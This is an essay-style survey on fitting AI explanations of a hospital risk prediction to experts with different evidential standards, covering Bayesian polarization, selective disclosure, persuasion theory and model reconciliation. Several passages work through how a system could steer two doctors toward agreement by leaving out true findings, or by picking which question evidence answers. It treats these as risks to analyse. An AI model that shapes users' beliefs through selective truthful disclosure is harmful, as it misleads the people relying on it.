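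A difference between historians and neuroscientists does not show that two doctors on the same ward need different explanations. Doctors who trust mechanisms and doctors who trust outcome figures may form separate communities within medicine, but someone would have to show that. The reference to vices also complicates the case for giving experts what they ask for. Suppose Dr A tends to believe any prediction that comes with a neat physiological story. The explanation with the outcome figures would then make Dr A a better judge of evidence. So an argument from epistemic virtue can support adapting an explanation against an expert's preference as easily as in line with it.

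Moruzzi, Ferrari and Riscica (2024), in *Biases, Epistemic Filters, and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to the case of the two doctors because they examine how people treat sources of evidence. An epistemic filter is whatever keeps evidence from counting for a person. With an omission filter, the evidence never reaches the person, perhaps because it is behind a paywall or too technical to understand. With a discredit filter, the evidence reaches the person, who disregards it because they distrust the source. The paper gives the example of two groups who are skeptical of a vaccine. One has not heard about the clinical trials and would probably change its mind if it did. The other has heard about them but thinks commercial interests make all such research unreliable. Moruzzi and colleagues do not assume either group is irrational, since each may be responding properly to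 the evidence that gets through.

They propose that developers find out which filters a user has and adjust the complexity, format and content of explanations to suit them. For example, a system could compare the concepts in a user's prompts with those in its own output. If the output uses many concepts from molecular biology and the prompts do not, the user probably has an omission filter, and plainer language would help. They present this as a sketch for future research and do not test it.

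The proposal is much less clear about discredit filters. If Dr A disregards outcome statistics, a system could leave them out, and Dr A would then never see a figure that ought to change the decision. It could look for equally good evidence from a source Dr A trusts, if there is any. Or it could show the statistics and point out that Dr A tends to discount them, which fits the paper's suggestion that users should learn about their own filters. All three would count as tailoring, but only the first leaves Dr A's filter fully in place. A developer would also need to know whether Dr A has a filter at all. A doctor who considers the statistics but gives them little weight is applying a standard, and may reject the same alert as a doctor who filters them out by never considering them.

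### Could anything count as an explanation?

The best-known objection to van Fraassen's theory is that, if nothing restricts the relevance relation, almost any truth can explain almost any other. In 1987, Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon asked why President Kennedy died on November 22, 1963, with the other dates of that year as the foils and "astral influence" as the relevance relation. A true description of where the planets were that day then bears the required relation to the topic, so under the theory it seems to explain the death.

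Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, reply that Kitcher and Salmon overlooked a restriction van Fraassen had stated: accepted science determines which factors are relevant, and context only chooses among them. Astrology is not accepted science, so a scientist should refuse the question about Kennedy instead of looking for the best astrological answer. The same restriction would stop a medical system from giving horoscopes to a doctor who believed in them.

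This restriction does not help choose between Dr A's and Dr B's standards, because medicine accepts both mechanisms and outcome statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more general problem that scientists sometimes agree a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something. In such cases, a rule that defers to accepted science gives no guidance. One could reply that no theory of explanation does better. A hospital can use the restriction to rule out absurd standards, but not to rank the respectable ones.

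Räz sees two threats to the objectivity of explanations in machine learning, one of which is that an explanation might depend too heavily on the person who receives it. Räz accepts that the audience and its purpose help determine what someone is asking, but rejects the more radical view that they also determine which answers are admissible. If they did, the quality of an explanation could depend on the listener's mood. For example, a borrower who asks for the smallest change that would reverse a refusal is asking about the boundary between the model's approvals and refusals, so facts about that boundary are relevant whatever the borrower would like to hear.

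The other threat is loss of truth. Because nobody could grasp a complete explanation, an explainer has to omit some things and usually distort others, and each distortion makes the explanation easier to follow but less accurate. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, go further than most in accepting this. They require a practical explanation to be relevant to the asker's purpose and to help the asker act in a more informed way, but only to approximate the truth. Räz thinks that neither threat is fully avoidable and asks, as a minimum, that explainers label their idealizations. Using a model simple enough to read directly reduces the loss of truth, and Räz cites results suggesting that such models can match opaque ones on tabular data, the kind found in a ward chart. But even if Dr A and Dr B could read every line of the model, they could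 still disagree about whether it provided a good enough reason.

### What the audience can settle

The arguments so far suggest that the audience determines what is relevant and the model determines what is true. This works well for adapting selection. Dr A and Dr B may choose different foils, but the model then determines the answers, and an auditor can check both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about theories of explanation in general. Even Hempel could accept that people want different things explained, but he could not accept that, once they have fully specified what they want explained, their interests also determine whether a given statement explains it.

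Adapting standards fits this division less neatly, because the model cannot be used to establish whether what the system tells either doctor is true. The hospital can fix this part of the problem by requiring separate evidence for each statement and having the system withhold any statement that lacks it.

But a true and relevant statement may still be weak support. Suppose that doctors find Dr A's mechanism in half of the patients who go on to deteriorate and in a quarter of those who do not. If a patient starts at the average risk of 10%, finding the mechanism raises the probability to

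(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.25) ≈ 0.18.

So the mechanism supports a risk of about 18%, and the other 22 percentage points of the prediction need other support. If Dr A accepts the 40% because the physiology makes sense, the system has misled Dr A about how strong the evidence is, even though its statement was true and met Dr A's standards.

The system could prevent this by reporting the 18% along with the mechanism. However, the calculation depends on how often the mechanism occurs in patients with each outcome, which is the sort of evidence that Dr B trusts and Dr A does not. Dr A might reply that averages over other patients do not show how strongly the mechanism is acting in this one. Letting the audience choose what is relevant determines what counts as evidence, but leaves open how much weight it should get and how much of it is enough. If permissivism is right, there may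 be several reasonable ways to settle those questions, and no information in the model or the patient's chart will determine which to use.

### The standards inside a generic explanation

A hospital would not avoid all this by giving everybody the same explanation, because explanation methods rest on their own assumptions about what an explanation is and how anyone could know it is a good one. Mattioli and colleagues show this with four methods that explain a neural network's output by working backward through the network to its inputs. The methods are technically similar, but Mattioli and colleagues assign each to a different philosophical paradigm.

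| Method | What it offers as an explanation | Main grounds for accepting it | Paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | How the output responds to small changes in each input | The result follows directly from the model | Logical positivist |
| Grad-CAM | A map of the image regions that mattered to the output | The map locates the object in the image | Contemporary realist |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Shares of the output, one for each input, that add up to roughly the whole | The resulting pictures look right to people | Interpretive |
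| Integrated Gradients | The difference between this input and a reference input | Arguments about the formal properties a method should have | Postmodern |

These grounds differ as much as Dr A's and Dr B's do. A person who thinks an explanation must follow from the model will not care whether a picture looks right. The labels are also open to dispute, and Mattioli and colleagues grant that the boundaries are not always clear. They class SHAP as realist and Integrated Gradients as postmodern, although both compare an input with some reference. One reason is that SHAP takes its reference from the training data, while the reference for Integrated Gradients may be arbitrary, but this is a small difference on which to base a philosophical distinction.

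The choice of baseline matters on the ward. The standard SHAP list explains why the patient's score is 40% rather than the average 10%, and in that comparison breathing rate contributes 14 percentage points. If the system used the patient in the next bed as the reference, breathing rate would contribute nothing, because the two patients breathe equally fast. Both lists would be correct. SHAP also has a fixed relevance relation, since only the model's inputs can appear on the list. A hospital that shows everyone the standard list has therefore chosen a foil and a kind of reason for them, and Dr A and Dr B might have chosen differently on both.

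Two experts can also take different meanings from the same list. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) describes explanation as follows: an analyst interprets evidence about a model and passes on an account of it, which the recipient then interprets through a different framework. Zhong offers this as a conceptual scheme and reports no experiment, but it fits the two doctors' different readings of raised lactate.

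A modest remedy, in line with Räz's demand for labels, would be a line above the list stating that the scores compare this patient with the average patient and cover only the model's inputs. Dr A would then know that the list does not describe a disease process, and Dr B would know that it is not evidence of the model's accuracy.

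## Can one true explanation push two experts in opposite directions?

An explanation that names only true findings can move Dr A toward accepting a prediction and Dr B toward rejecting it, even if both reason perfectly by their own standards. Basic probability theory shows how this happens, and how a system could bring the two doctors into agreement by leaving something out of the explanation.

### Two doctors and three findings

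Bayes' rule describes how new evidence should change a person's confidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 75% means odds of 3. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the patient will deteriorate, divided by the probability of seeing it if the patient won't. A ratio above 1 raises confidence that the patient will deteriorate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

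Suppose the model flags a new patient whose chart neither doctor has opened. After seeing only the prediction, both put the chance of deterioration at 50%. The explanation then lists three findings: the patient is breathing fast, left the hospital less than a month ago, and has come back for a planned procedure.

The doctors' different standards lead them to give the same finding different likelihood ratios. Dr A goes by mechanisms. Fast breathing suggests that the body is struggling to get rid of acid, so Dr A gives it a ratio of 3. A recent discharge and a planned admission don't point to any bodily process, so Dr A gives each a ratio of 1. Dr B goes by the ward's records. Fast breathing was half as common among patients who deteriorated as among those who did not, perhaps because nurses treat it early, so Dr B gives it a ratio of 0.5. A recent discharge was three times as common among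 those who deteriorated, and a planned admission was half as common, so Dr B gives them ratios of 3 and 0.5. Dr A knows these figures but does not think they reveal much about an individual patient.

If the findings are independent of one another among patients with the same outcome, each doctor can multiply the ratios.

| Findings shown | Dr A's ratio | Dr A's new probability | Dr B's ratio | Dr B's new probability |
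|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing | 3 | 75% | 1/2 | 33% |
| Recent discharge | 1 | 50% | 3 | 75% |
| Planned admission | 1 | 50% | 1/2 | 33% |
| All three | 3 | 75% | 3/4 | 43% |

Fast breathing alone moves the doctors from full agreement to 75% and 33%. The complete list still leaves them at 75% and 43%. But if the system shows Dr A the complete list and Dr B only the recent discharge, both arrive at 75%. Everything the system told them was true, but they agree because it left out two findings for Dr B. If Dr B's threshold for calling the intensive care team is 50%, he or she would call after the selected explanation but not after the full one.

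### When moving apart is rational

Psychologists have often treated this kind of divergence as a failure of reasoning. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two fictional studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it does not. Both groups became surer of their original view. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that ideal Bayesians could respond the same way, though they do not claim that the participants reasoned this way.

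They give the example of an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes the opposite, and neither has made a reasoning error.

If two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each of two hypotheses, they have the same likelihood ratio and must move in the same direction, however far apart they started. They can move in opposite directions only if they disagree about something else that affects the evidence, such as who is playing white. On the ward, the doctors might disagree about whether nurses have already treated the patient's fast breathing. Suppose both accept a ratio of 3 for untreated patients and 1/2 for treated ones. If Dr A assumes that this patient is untreated and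 Dr B assumes the opposite, they will have exactly the ratios in the table. A note in the patient's chart would then resolve the disagreement, because the doctors share the same standards and differ only about a fact. If Dr A instead refuses to count ward records as evidence about an individual, no fact about the patient will remove the difference.

Jern and colleagues gave 417 people an invented diagnosis problem. A patient had one of four diseases, which were divided into two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was. Participants judged which class the patient's disease belonged to, then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one test pointed to the most common disease and the other to the rarest, which was in the other class. A Bayesian would suspect that the test pointing to the rarest disease was wrong, and would become more confident in the class that already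 seemed more likely. A Bayesian who had seen a chart with the frequencies reversed would become more confident in the other class. When the researchers first asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% of participants became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group whose test results did not distinguish between diseases within a class. Without that question, the most common response was to become less certain. The researchers call these results "qualified support" for their account.

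Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the test with 314 people. In their version, an ideal Bayesian who began at 65% should have risen to 83%, and one who began at 35% should have fallen to 17%. About 45% of participants became more certain, compared with 31% of the control group, but the average change in certainty was nearly the same in both groups. The best-fitting model was limited to two hypotheses at a time. The participants were members of the public judging made-up diseases, so the results apply to disagreeing experts only by analogy, but they suggest that people sometimes diverge less than Bayes' rule prescribes.

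People's beliefs can also diverge because they pay different amounts of attention. In the model in *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024), two people who receive the same signal update their beliefs in opposite directions only if one examines just its first part and the other examines all of it. A generic explanation may therefore give two busy doctors different evidence. If Dr B stops reading after "fast breathing", the full list will have the same effect on Dr B as its first line alone.

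### Would more evidence bring them together?

Experts at a hospital may still disagree after seeing plenty of data. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed that a Bayesian who does not rule out the truth from the start will eventually learn it if the signals are informative, so two people who see the same signals should end up agreeing. However, the usual versions of this result assume that people know how the signals relate to the truth. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) prove that a vanishingly small doubt about this relationship can prevent agreement.

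Their simplest example can be adapted to an audit of the ward's model. Suppose Dr A expects about 70% of audited alerts to be right if the model is sound and 30% if it is faulty, while Dr B expects 75% and 25%. Each also allows a tiny chance that the audits reveal nothing about whether the model is sound. After thousands of audits, the share of correct alerts settles at 70%. Dr A is now almost certain that the model is sound. Dr B, who expected 75% or 25%, decides that the audits must be uninformative and returns to their original opinion. If one doctor initially gave the model a 1/3 chance of being sound and the other gave it 2/3, their estimates will end up at least 1/3 apart whatever the audits find, even though both were nearly certain beforehand that they would learn the truth.

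The doctors will not necessarily stay divided. Whether a small doubt divides them depends on its mathematical form, in particular on how quickly the probability of surprising frequencies falls. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that, when the doubt is small enough, the two people's beliefs will be very close for a long time before they separate. A hospital may well replace its model before then.

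Evidence can also divide people who agree about its reliability. *Change My View?* (2026) describes models by Freeborn in which people who differ only in their background beliefs split into opposing camps as they receive identical data. More data can then entrench the split. In *Bayesian Polarization*, Danenberg (2025) finds that public information can persistently polarize ideal Bayesians on every issue at once, but that some stronger forms of polarization are inconsistent with Bayesian reasoning.

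### Choosing what each doctor sees

If Dr B knows how the system chooses its findings, Dr B can allow for the choice. Suppose the system has three findings and shows whichever one most favors the prediction by Dr B's standards, picking at random if there is a tie. Suppose also that each finding could have turned out either favorable, with a ratio of 3, or unfavorable, with a ratio of 1/2. These ratios imply that each finding has a 60% chance of being favorable if the patient will deteriorate and a 20% chance if not. The probability that the system has at least one favorable finding to show is then:

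- 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 if the patient will deteriorate
- 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 if the patient will not

The likelihood ratio for being shown a favorable finding is therefore 0.936 / 0.488, or about 1.9 instead of 3. Dr B should move to 66%, not 75%. If the system had ten findings to choose from, it would nearly always have something favorable to show, and Dr B should move to only 53%.

If none of the three findings is favorable, Dr B's confidence should fall to 11%. Before seeing anything, Dr B should expect to reach 66% with probability 0.71 and 11% with probability 0.29, which averages to the original 50%. Dorst (2023) explains in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian assumptions require this balance whatever a person's evidential standards are, so people cannot rationally predict which way their opinion will shift. Dorst rejects those assumptions, but a doctor who knows that the system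 selects favorable findings and still takes each one at face value will be too confident on average.

Even a correct discount does not make up for the missing findings. In the original case, Dr B would be at 43% after seeing all three findings, so 66% is still much too high for this patient. The discount makes Dr B's confidence right on average across many patients, but it doesn't provide the evidence about this patient that the full list would.

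If the system hides its selection, Dr B cannot work out how much to discount the finding. Dr B may assume that the system always reports recent discharges and move to 75%. A suspicious doctor could discount anyway, but would then undervalue findings from a system that did not select them. Dr B also needs to know how the system selected the finding. If it went down a fixed list, stopped at the first favorable finding and reported the second one, Dr B could infer that the first was unfavorable. The combined ratio would be 1/2 × 3, and Dr B should move to 60%.

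The discussion of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* includes a game-show version of this problem. A contestant chooses the first of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens the second to reveal an empty room. Whether the contestant should switch to the third door depends on the host's rule for opening doors, even though the contestant sees the same empty room under each rule. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant did not choose, the contestant should switch. If the host always opens the second door, switching makes no difference. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already chosen the door with the prize, the contestant should stay.

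*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) shows that when an evaluator anticipates selection, a selected sample can be more informative than an unselected one, depending on how the noise in the data is distributed. But people may not allow for selection as well as the theory assumes. The laboratory experiment *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* increased the number of attributes that senders could disclose from one to two. Senders expected receivers to become more skeptical about anything left undisclosed and revealed more unfavorable information, but receivers did not become more skeptical. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had senders choose verifiable evidence from a larger pool so that they could measure the effects of selecting and concealing evidence separately. Their results matched the theory's main qualitative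 predictions.

Disclosing the rule does not remove the system's influence either. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) describes a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. He expects 1.7, while the politician thinks 1 is by far the likeliest value and expects only 1.1. Each knows that the other disagrees. The politician thinks a pilot study that revealed the exact benefit would probably lower the bureaucrat's effort, so he commissions one that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, the bureaucrat's effort falls to 1.5. If it is not, his effort rises to 1.83, because he thinks 2 is much likelier than 1. The politician is 90% sure of the second result, so he expects an average effort of 1.8, compared with 1.7 without the pilot,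 even though the bureaucrat knows exactly how the pilot works and its result is true.

The politician gains by choosing which question the study answers, and a system makes the same kind of choice when it adapts selection. Alonso and Câmara prove that this gain is possible for almost every pair of prior beliefs if there are at least three possible states and the receiver's action depends only on the value he expects. In their model, both sides agree about what each result would mean. But a system with information about how Dr A's and Dr B's likelihood ratios differ would have another way to influence them.

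The doctors themselves might both prefer full disclosure. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when two people have different priors, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to their own view, on average. But the theorem is about different priors, so Dr A can't rely on it if Dr B will judge the evidence by different standards.

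### Ratios can change

The worked example simplifies how doctors combine evidence. The model had already used the three findings to make its prediction, so each ratio has to measure only what a finding adds once the doctor has seen that prediction, or the doctor counts the same evidence twice. Findings may also overlap. If Dr A gave fast breathing and raised lactate a ratio of 3 each, multiplying the ratios would take Dr A from 50% to 90%. But if both are signs of the same buildup of acid, the second adds little and the answer should be closer to 75%. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, study how a sender can persuade someone who overlooks this sort of dependence.

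A more serious limitation is that the example treats each doctor's standards as fixed numbers. Experts can revise their view of what a finding means, sometimes because of the evidence itself. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate for promotion with five papers in the journal will impress her more than one with three, but a candidate with 2,000 will make her doubt what she heard. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that the usual form of Bayesian updating is too rigid for some cases of this kind. When someone learns a fact, it keeps all probabilities conditional on that fact unchanged, but people who learn that something is true may also change their minds about what made it true. A doctor who learns that a patient is breathing fast may learn at the same time that the cause is acid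 and not pain.

Experts can also revise a ratio when somebody gives them a reason. Dr A might give the ward's records more weight after learning that they come from patients very similar to this one. Dr B gives fast breathing a ratio of 1/2 because of records from a ward where nurses usually treat it early. Suppose the explanation adds that the ward has been short of staff all week and nobody has treated this patient. Dr B might then accept Dr A's ratio of 3 for fast breathing while keeping the other two ratios. The full list would take Dr B to 82%, and the system would not need to leave anything out.

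## How can a system fit its explanation to a particular expert?

To give Dr B the right reason, a system would first need the information that Dr B's doubts about fast breathing come from the ward's records. Developers have tried several ways to get such information. The simplest is to assign the expert a role, such as clinician or data scientist. A system can also use a model of the expert's beliefs, a ranking of their priorities, their replies in a conversation, or a history of their judgments. Most of these methods adapt wording or selection, and only a few can adapt standards.

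### Fixed evidence, different narratives

A cautious developer can fix the evidence first and then adapt how the system presents it. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, describe a system of this kind called XstrAI, which explains one prediction separately to clinicians, patients and data scientists. It works in four steps:

1. The system records the prediction, the patient's data, the SHAP scores and a set of rules about what the text may claim on an ExplanationCard. All three narratives start from the same card, and no later step can alter it.
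2. A language model called the Framer plans the narrative for one audience, including the order of the factors, the tone and any cautions.
3. A second model, the Narrator, writes the text from the card and the plan.
4. A third model, the Reviewer, compares the text with the card. It looks for invented facts, SHAP scores with the wrong direction or size, causal or diagnostic claims, medical advice, and language that does not suit the audience. If it finds a problem, it sends the text back to the Framer, the Narrator or both, at most twice.

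In one case, the Narrator listed all of a patient's main factors as reasons why the model had predicted a stroke, but two of them, hypertension status and gender, had counted against that prediction. The Reviewer detected the error and requested a new version.

Musicco and colleagues tested XstrAI on models that predict diabetes and stroke, and compared it with 11 alternatives, some of them single prompts. The judges were three language models from different model families than those XstrAI uses. They matched every XstrAI narrative to its intended audience, whereas guessing would have matched a third of them. They ranked XstrAI first for clinicians and patients, but third for data scientists, behind two single prompts that simply named the audience.

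The judges agreed much less when ranking explanations for clinicians than for the other audiences. Krippendorff's alpha for clinicians was 0.34 on the diabetes data and 0.45 on the stroke data, compared with at least 0.82 for patients and data scientists. Musicco and colleagues attribute this to the variety of acceptable clinical styles. If they are right, knowing that someone is a clinician may not be enough to choose the best explanation for them, although the judges were language models, not doctors.

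For clinicians and data scientists, XstrAI adapts little more than wording. When another language model read the clinician narratives, it recovered the direction of essentially every SHAP score and nearly all of the ranking. For patients, XstrAI also adapts the selection of evidence, leaving out numerical values and moving factors that the patient could change, such as body mass index, up the list by an average of 0.6 places. From these narratives, the same model recovered the right direction for only about 70% of the factors, compared with 99% for the single prompts written for patients. Some of the shortfall may come from omissions, because the related measure for numerical values gives a narrative zero when it leaves them out. Even so, the patient narratives did not convey all the evidence fixed on the card.

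Fifteen people, five from each audience, also rated XstrAI's narratives. Clinicians gave them an average of 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.1 for trust, while patients gave 3.5 and 3.0. But each person read only the narratives written for their own group, so the ratings do not show whether tailoring helped. Because XstrAI tailors narratives to groups, Dr A and Dr B would both have received the clinician narrative.

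*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) also varies the explanation method. For each case, the system runs SHAP, LIME and Anchor (which gives a short rule that is enough to secure the prediction), then picks one using measures of explanation quality. A language model writes up the result for a machine learning engineer, a domain expert or a non-technical user. The choice of method depends on the case, not the reader, so the reader's profile mainly affects wording. A language model also simulated the satisfaction ratings, so they are weak evidence of what real doctors want.

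XstrAI's Reviewer compares the text with SHAP scores, so it would miss any fault in the scores. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks explanations against the predictive model. It splits a draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones by changing the input and running the model again. For example, if a draft says that lactate drove an alert, then replacing the patient's lactate with a normal value should lower the model's score. The researchers tried the method on models that play a survival game, and had a language model predict from each explanation what the player would do in altered situations. The predictions were right 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the best existing approach and 18% when the explaining model only reflected on its own draft. A hospital could use this test on any narrative about what drove a prediction,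 but not on Dr A's mechanism.

### Finding the facts that a person lacks

Two people with the same role can believe different things. In model reconciliation, a system keeps a model of what a person believes and looks for the smallest set of changes to those beliefs that would make its own conclusion follow from them. This adapts the selection of facts to each person, who hears only the ones they need.

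*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduces the idea with a robot that has to carry a block across a room. The robot must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. A person who thinks the robot can simply drive off will see no point in tucking in the arm.

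Let R be the robot's model of the task and H the person's. The plan is optimal in R but not in H. An explanation is a set of changes to H, each bringing it closer to R. It is complete if the plan is optimal in the changed H, and minimal if no smaller set would achieve this. To find a minimal explanation, the algorithm starts from H and tries sets of changes, smallest first, until the plan becomes optimal.

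In the example, it is enough to tell the person that the robot can move only with its arm tucked in. The person still does not know that the torso must be down as well, or that tucking in the arm lowers it automatically. If they later learn that the torso must be down, but not that tucking in the arm lowers it, the plan will seem impossible. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can upset it in this way, and a monotonic explanation may have to be longer. A doctor who has heard only the minimum could be unsettled just as easily by a true remark from a colleague.

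Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot already knows what the person believes. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues drop this assumption and train a simple model to predict which information would help. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) presents a logical version in which the system assigns probabilities to the beliefs a person might hold, and an explanation can withdraw statements as well as add them.

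In *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) extend the method to several people at once. Their example is a robot searching a damaged building for a commander with an outdated map. The robot is unsure about four of the commander's beliefs, so the commander could have any of 2⁴ = 16 models. The robot looks for a single set of changes to the commander's model that would make its plan the best in all 16 cases. They call this set a conformant explanation. A group of users is a special case in which each member has one of the possible models.

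The robot can build and check two extreme models instead of checking all 16. Everything is as easy as possible in one and as hard as possible in the other. If no plan beats the robot's own in the easiest model, none can in a harder model, where there are fewer alternatives. If its plan also works in the hardest model, it works in all of them.

A toy example shows why separate explanations may not be enough. Dr A and Dr B are looking at the same screen, and neither has seen the patient's latest lactate result, which is raised. Dr A will accept the prediction if the patient has both fast breathing and raised lactate. Dr B will accept it if the study that validated the tool covered patients like this one, but wrongly believes that the study excluded people with raised lactate. The smallest explanations are:

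- **For Dr A alone:** the patient's lactate is raised.
- **For Dr B alone:** nothing, because Dr B assumes that the lactate is normal and that the study therefore applies.
- **For both:** the patient's lactate is raised, and the study included such patients.

If the system put Dr A's explanation on the shared screen, Dr B would stop accepting the prediction. The joint explanation avoids this, although Dr A doesn't need its second fact. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that unnecessary information can annoy people and reduce their trust. They suggest that the system first ask people questions to narrow down what they believe.

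In the robot examples, a joint explanation always exists. In the worst case, the robot can report every difference between its model and the person's, and a person who shares the robot's whole model will judge the plan as the robot does. The toy hospital example has no such guarantee, because the doctors have different tests for accepting a prediction. If nobody had ever validated the tool, no fact about the patient would satisfy Dr B. The method cannot distinguish a false belief from a standard, so it would allow a developer to restore the guarantee by treating Dr B's test as one more mistaken belief and correcting it. But the system would then be replacing Dr B's standards with its own.

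### Arguments for people with different priorities

In 2003, the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon introduced value-based argumentation, which represents people's priorities explicitly. He designed it for disputes about what to do. In a standard example, a diabetic who has run out of insulin takes some from another person's house. The objection that this is theft will sway somebody who ranks property above life, but not somebody with the opposite ranking.

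The framework consists of a set of arguments, a record of which arguments attack which, and the value each argument appeals to. An audience is defined by how it ranks the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. If the attacks do not form a circle, one can easily work out what an audience will accept by accepting every argument that faces no successful attack, rejecting the arguments that these defeat, and repeating the process with what is left. An argument is objectively acceptable if every possible audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if at least one does.

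Bench-Capon had social values in mind, but kinds of evidence can play the same part. Suppose that Dr A ranks mechanisms above outcome figures and Dr B ranks them the other way round. There are three arguments:

- **P (mechanism):** The patient will probably deteriorate, because acid is building up in the blood and making the patient breathe fast.
- **Q (outcome figures):** Fast breathing is a poor reason to expect deterioration on this ward, because it was half as common among patients who deteriorated as among those who did not.
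- **R (outcome figures):** Those figures come from patients whom nurses treated early. Among untreated patients, like this one, fast breathing was three times as common among those who deteriorated.

Q attacks P, and R attacks Q. Nothing attacks R, so both doctors accept it. R and Q appeal to the same value, so R defeats Q for both doctors. That leaves nothing to defeat P, so both doctors accept it too. P is therefore objectively acceptable, even though it appeals to a mechanism and Dr B ranks mechanisms second.

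Suppose the system replaces R with an argument from physiology, such as that early treatment clears the acid and this patient has had none. The new argument still defeats Q for Dr A. It doesn't defeat Q for Dr B, because Q rests on the value that Dr B ranks higher, so for Dr B, Q stands and defeats P.

| Reply to Q | Dr A accepts | Dr B accepts | Objectively acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P and Q | Q | Q |
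| From a mechanism | P and the reply | Q and the reply | The reply |
| From outcome figures | P and the reply | P and the reply | P and the reply |

With no reply, Dr A accepts both P and Q, in effect treating the ward's figures as true but not decisive.

So to persuade Dr B, the system has to answer Dr B's objection with the kind of evidence Dr B ranks first, but it can keep the mechanism in P. If it chooses its reply to suit the expert, it is adapting to that expert's standards. But if it finds a reply based on outcome figures, it can give both doctors the same three arguments, and the explanation doesn't need to adapt.

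The framework is cruder than most experts' reasoning. Because it ranks values without weighting them, even Dr A's weakest argument from mechanism would withstand an attack from the largest trial. The number of possible audiences also grows quickly, from 2 with two values to 120 with five. Somebody also has to write the arguments, assign their values and decide which ones attack which. These choices give a developer a great deal of influence. If the system had left out Q and R, nothing would have attacked P, and P would have been objectively acceptable by default.

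### Learning from an expert's replies

A system that does not know an expert's beliefs or priorities can try to discover them in conversation. *Providing personalized Explanations* (Luo, Studer and Dastani, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot why they should drink more water. The chatbot answers that sick people lose fluid, so they should drink more. The user responds to each part of the answer, agreeing that they are sick but not seeing why this would make them lose fluid.

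The chatbot can now either explain the fluid loss or give a different argument for the same conclusion. It chooses the explanation with the fewest parts that it is unsure the user can justify, and breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest steps. It replies that being sick makes people thirsty, so they should drink more. The user accepts every part, and the conversation ends.

An explanation in this system is a tree of statements, and the user marks each one 1 or 0. If the user accepts the premises of a step but not its conclusion, the system infers that the step itself is the problem. If the user also rejects a premise, their answers don't show whether they accept the step, so the system draws no conclusion about it. Luo and colleagues prove that if the system has an explanation whose every part the user can justify, it can reach that explanation through conversation. There are only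 finitely many explanations to try, and the system never discards the right one as long as the user replies truthfully. *Tailoring explanations through conversation*, a journal version of this work, appeared in 2025.

On the ward, the system might start by explaining the mechanism. Dr B would accept that the patient is breathing fast and that acid is building up, but reject the inference from this to a 40% risk. The system would then cite the tool's track record instead, which Dr B would accept. The system would have adapted to Dr B's standards without representing them anywhere.

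However, it could not determine whether Dr B had failed to follow the first explanation or had followed it and found it inadequate. Luo and colleagues model understanding and leave acceptance to future work. In their example, a police officer hears that a driver was speeding to get to a party. The officer understands the explanation but does not accept it as an excuse. Dr A and Dr B likewise disagree about whether an explanation is acceptable.

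The proof also offers less protection on a ward than it might seem to. It applies only if a suitable explanation exists, so if nobody knows of a mechanism, the system will eventually have no more explanations to offer Dr A. In the logic that Luo and colleagues use, people can have a full justification only for what is true, so no explanation can convince a user of something false. But real doctors can find a reason convincing and still be wrong. If the system stops as soon as the doctor is satisfied, nothing would prompt it to present the opposing evidence.

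### Learning from an expert's past judgments

A system could study how an expert has judged and explained earlier cases instead of questioning the expert. Few public datasets allow this, because the same people must have answered the same long series of items and given their reasons. In 2026, two teams used a collection of about 500 pairs of short texts. Four annotators decided whether the first text implied the second, contradicted it or left it open, and wrote a sentence to justify each answer. The annotators were three master's students and a postdoctoral researcher, and the task needed no specialist knowledge, so the results apply to experts like Dr A and Dr B only by analogy.

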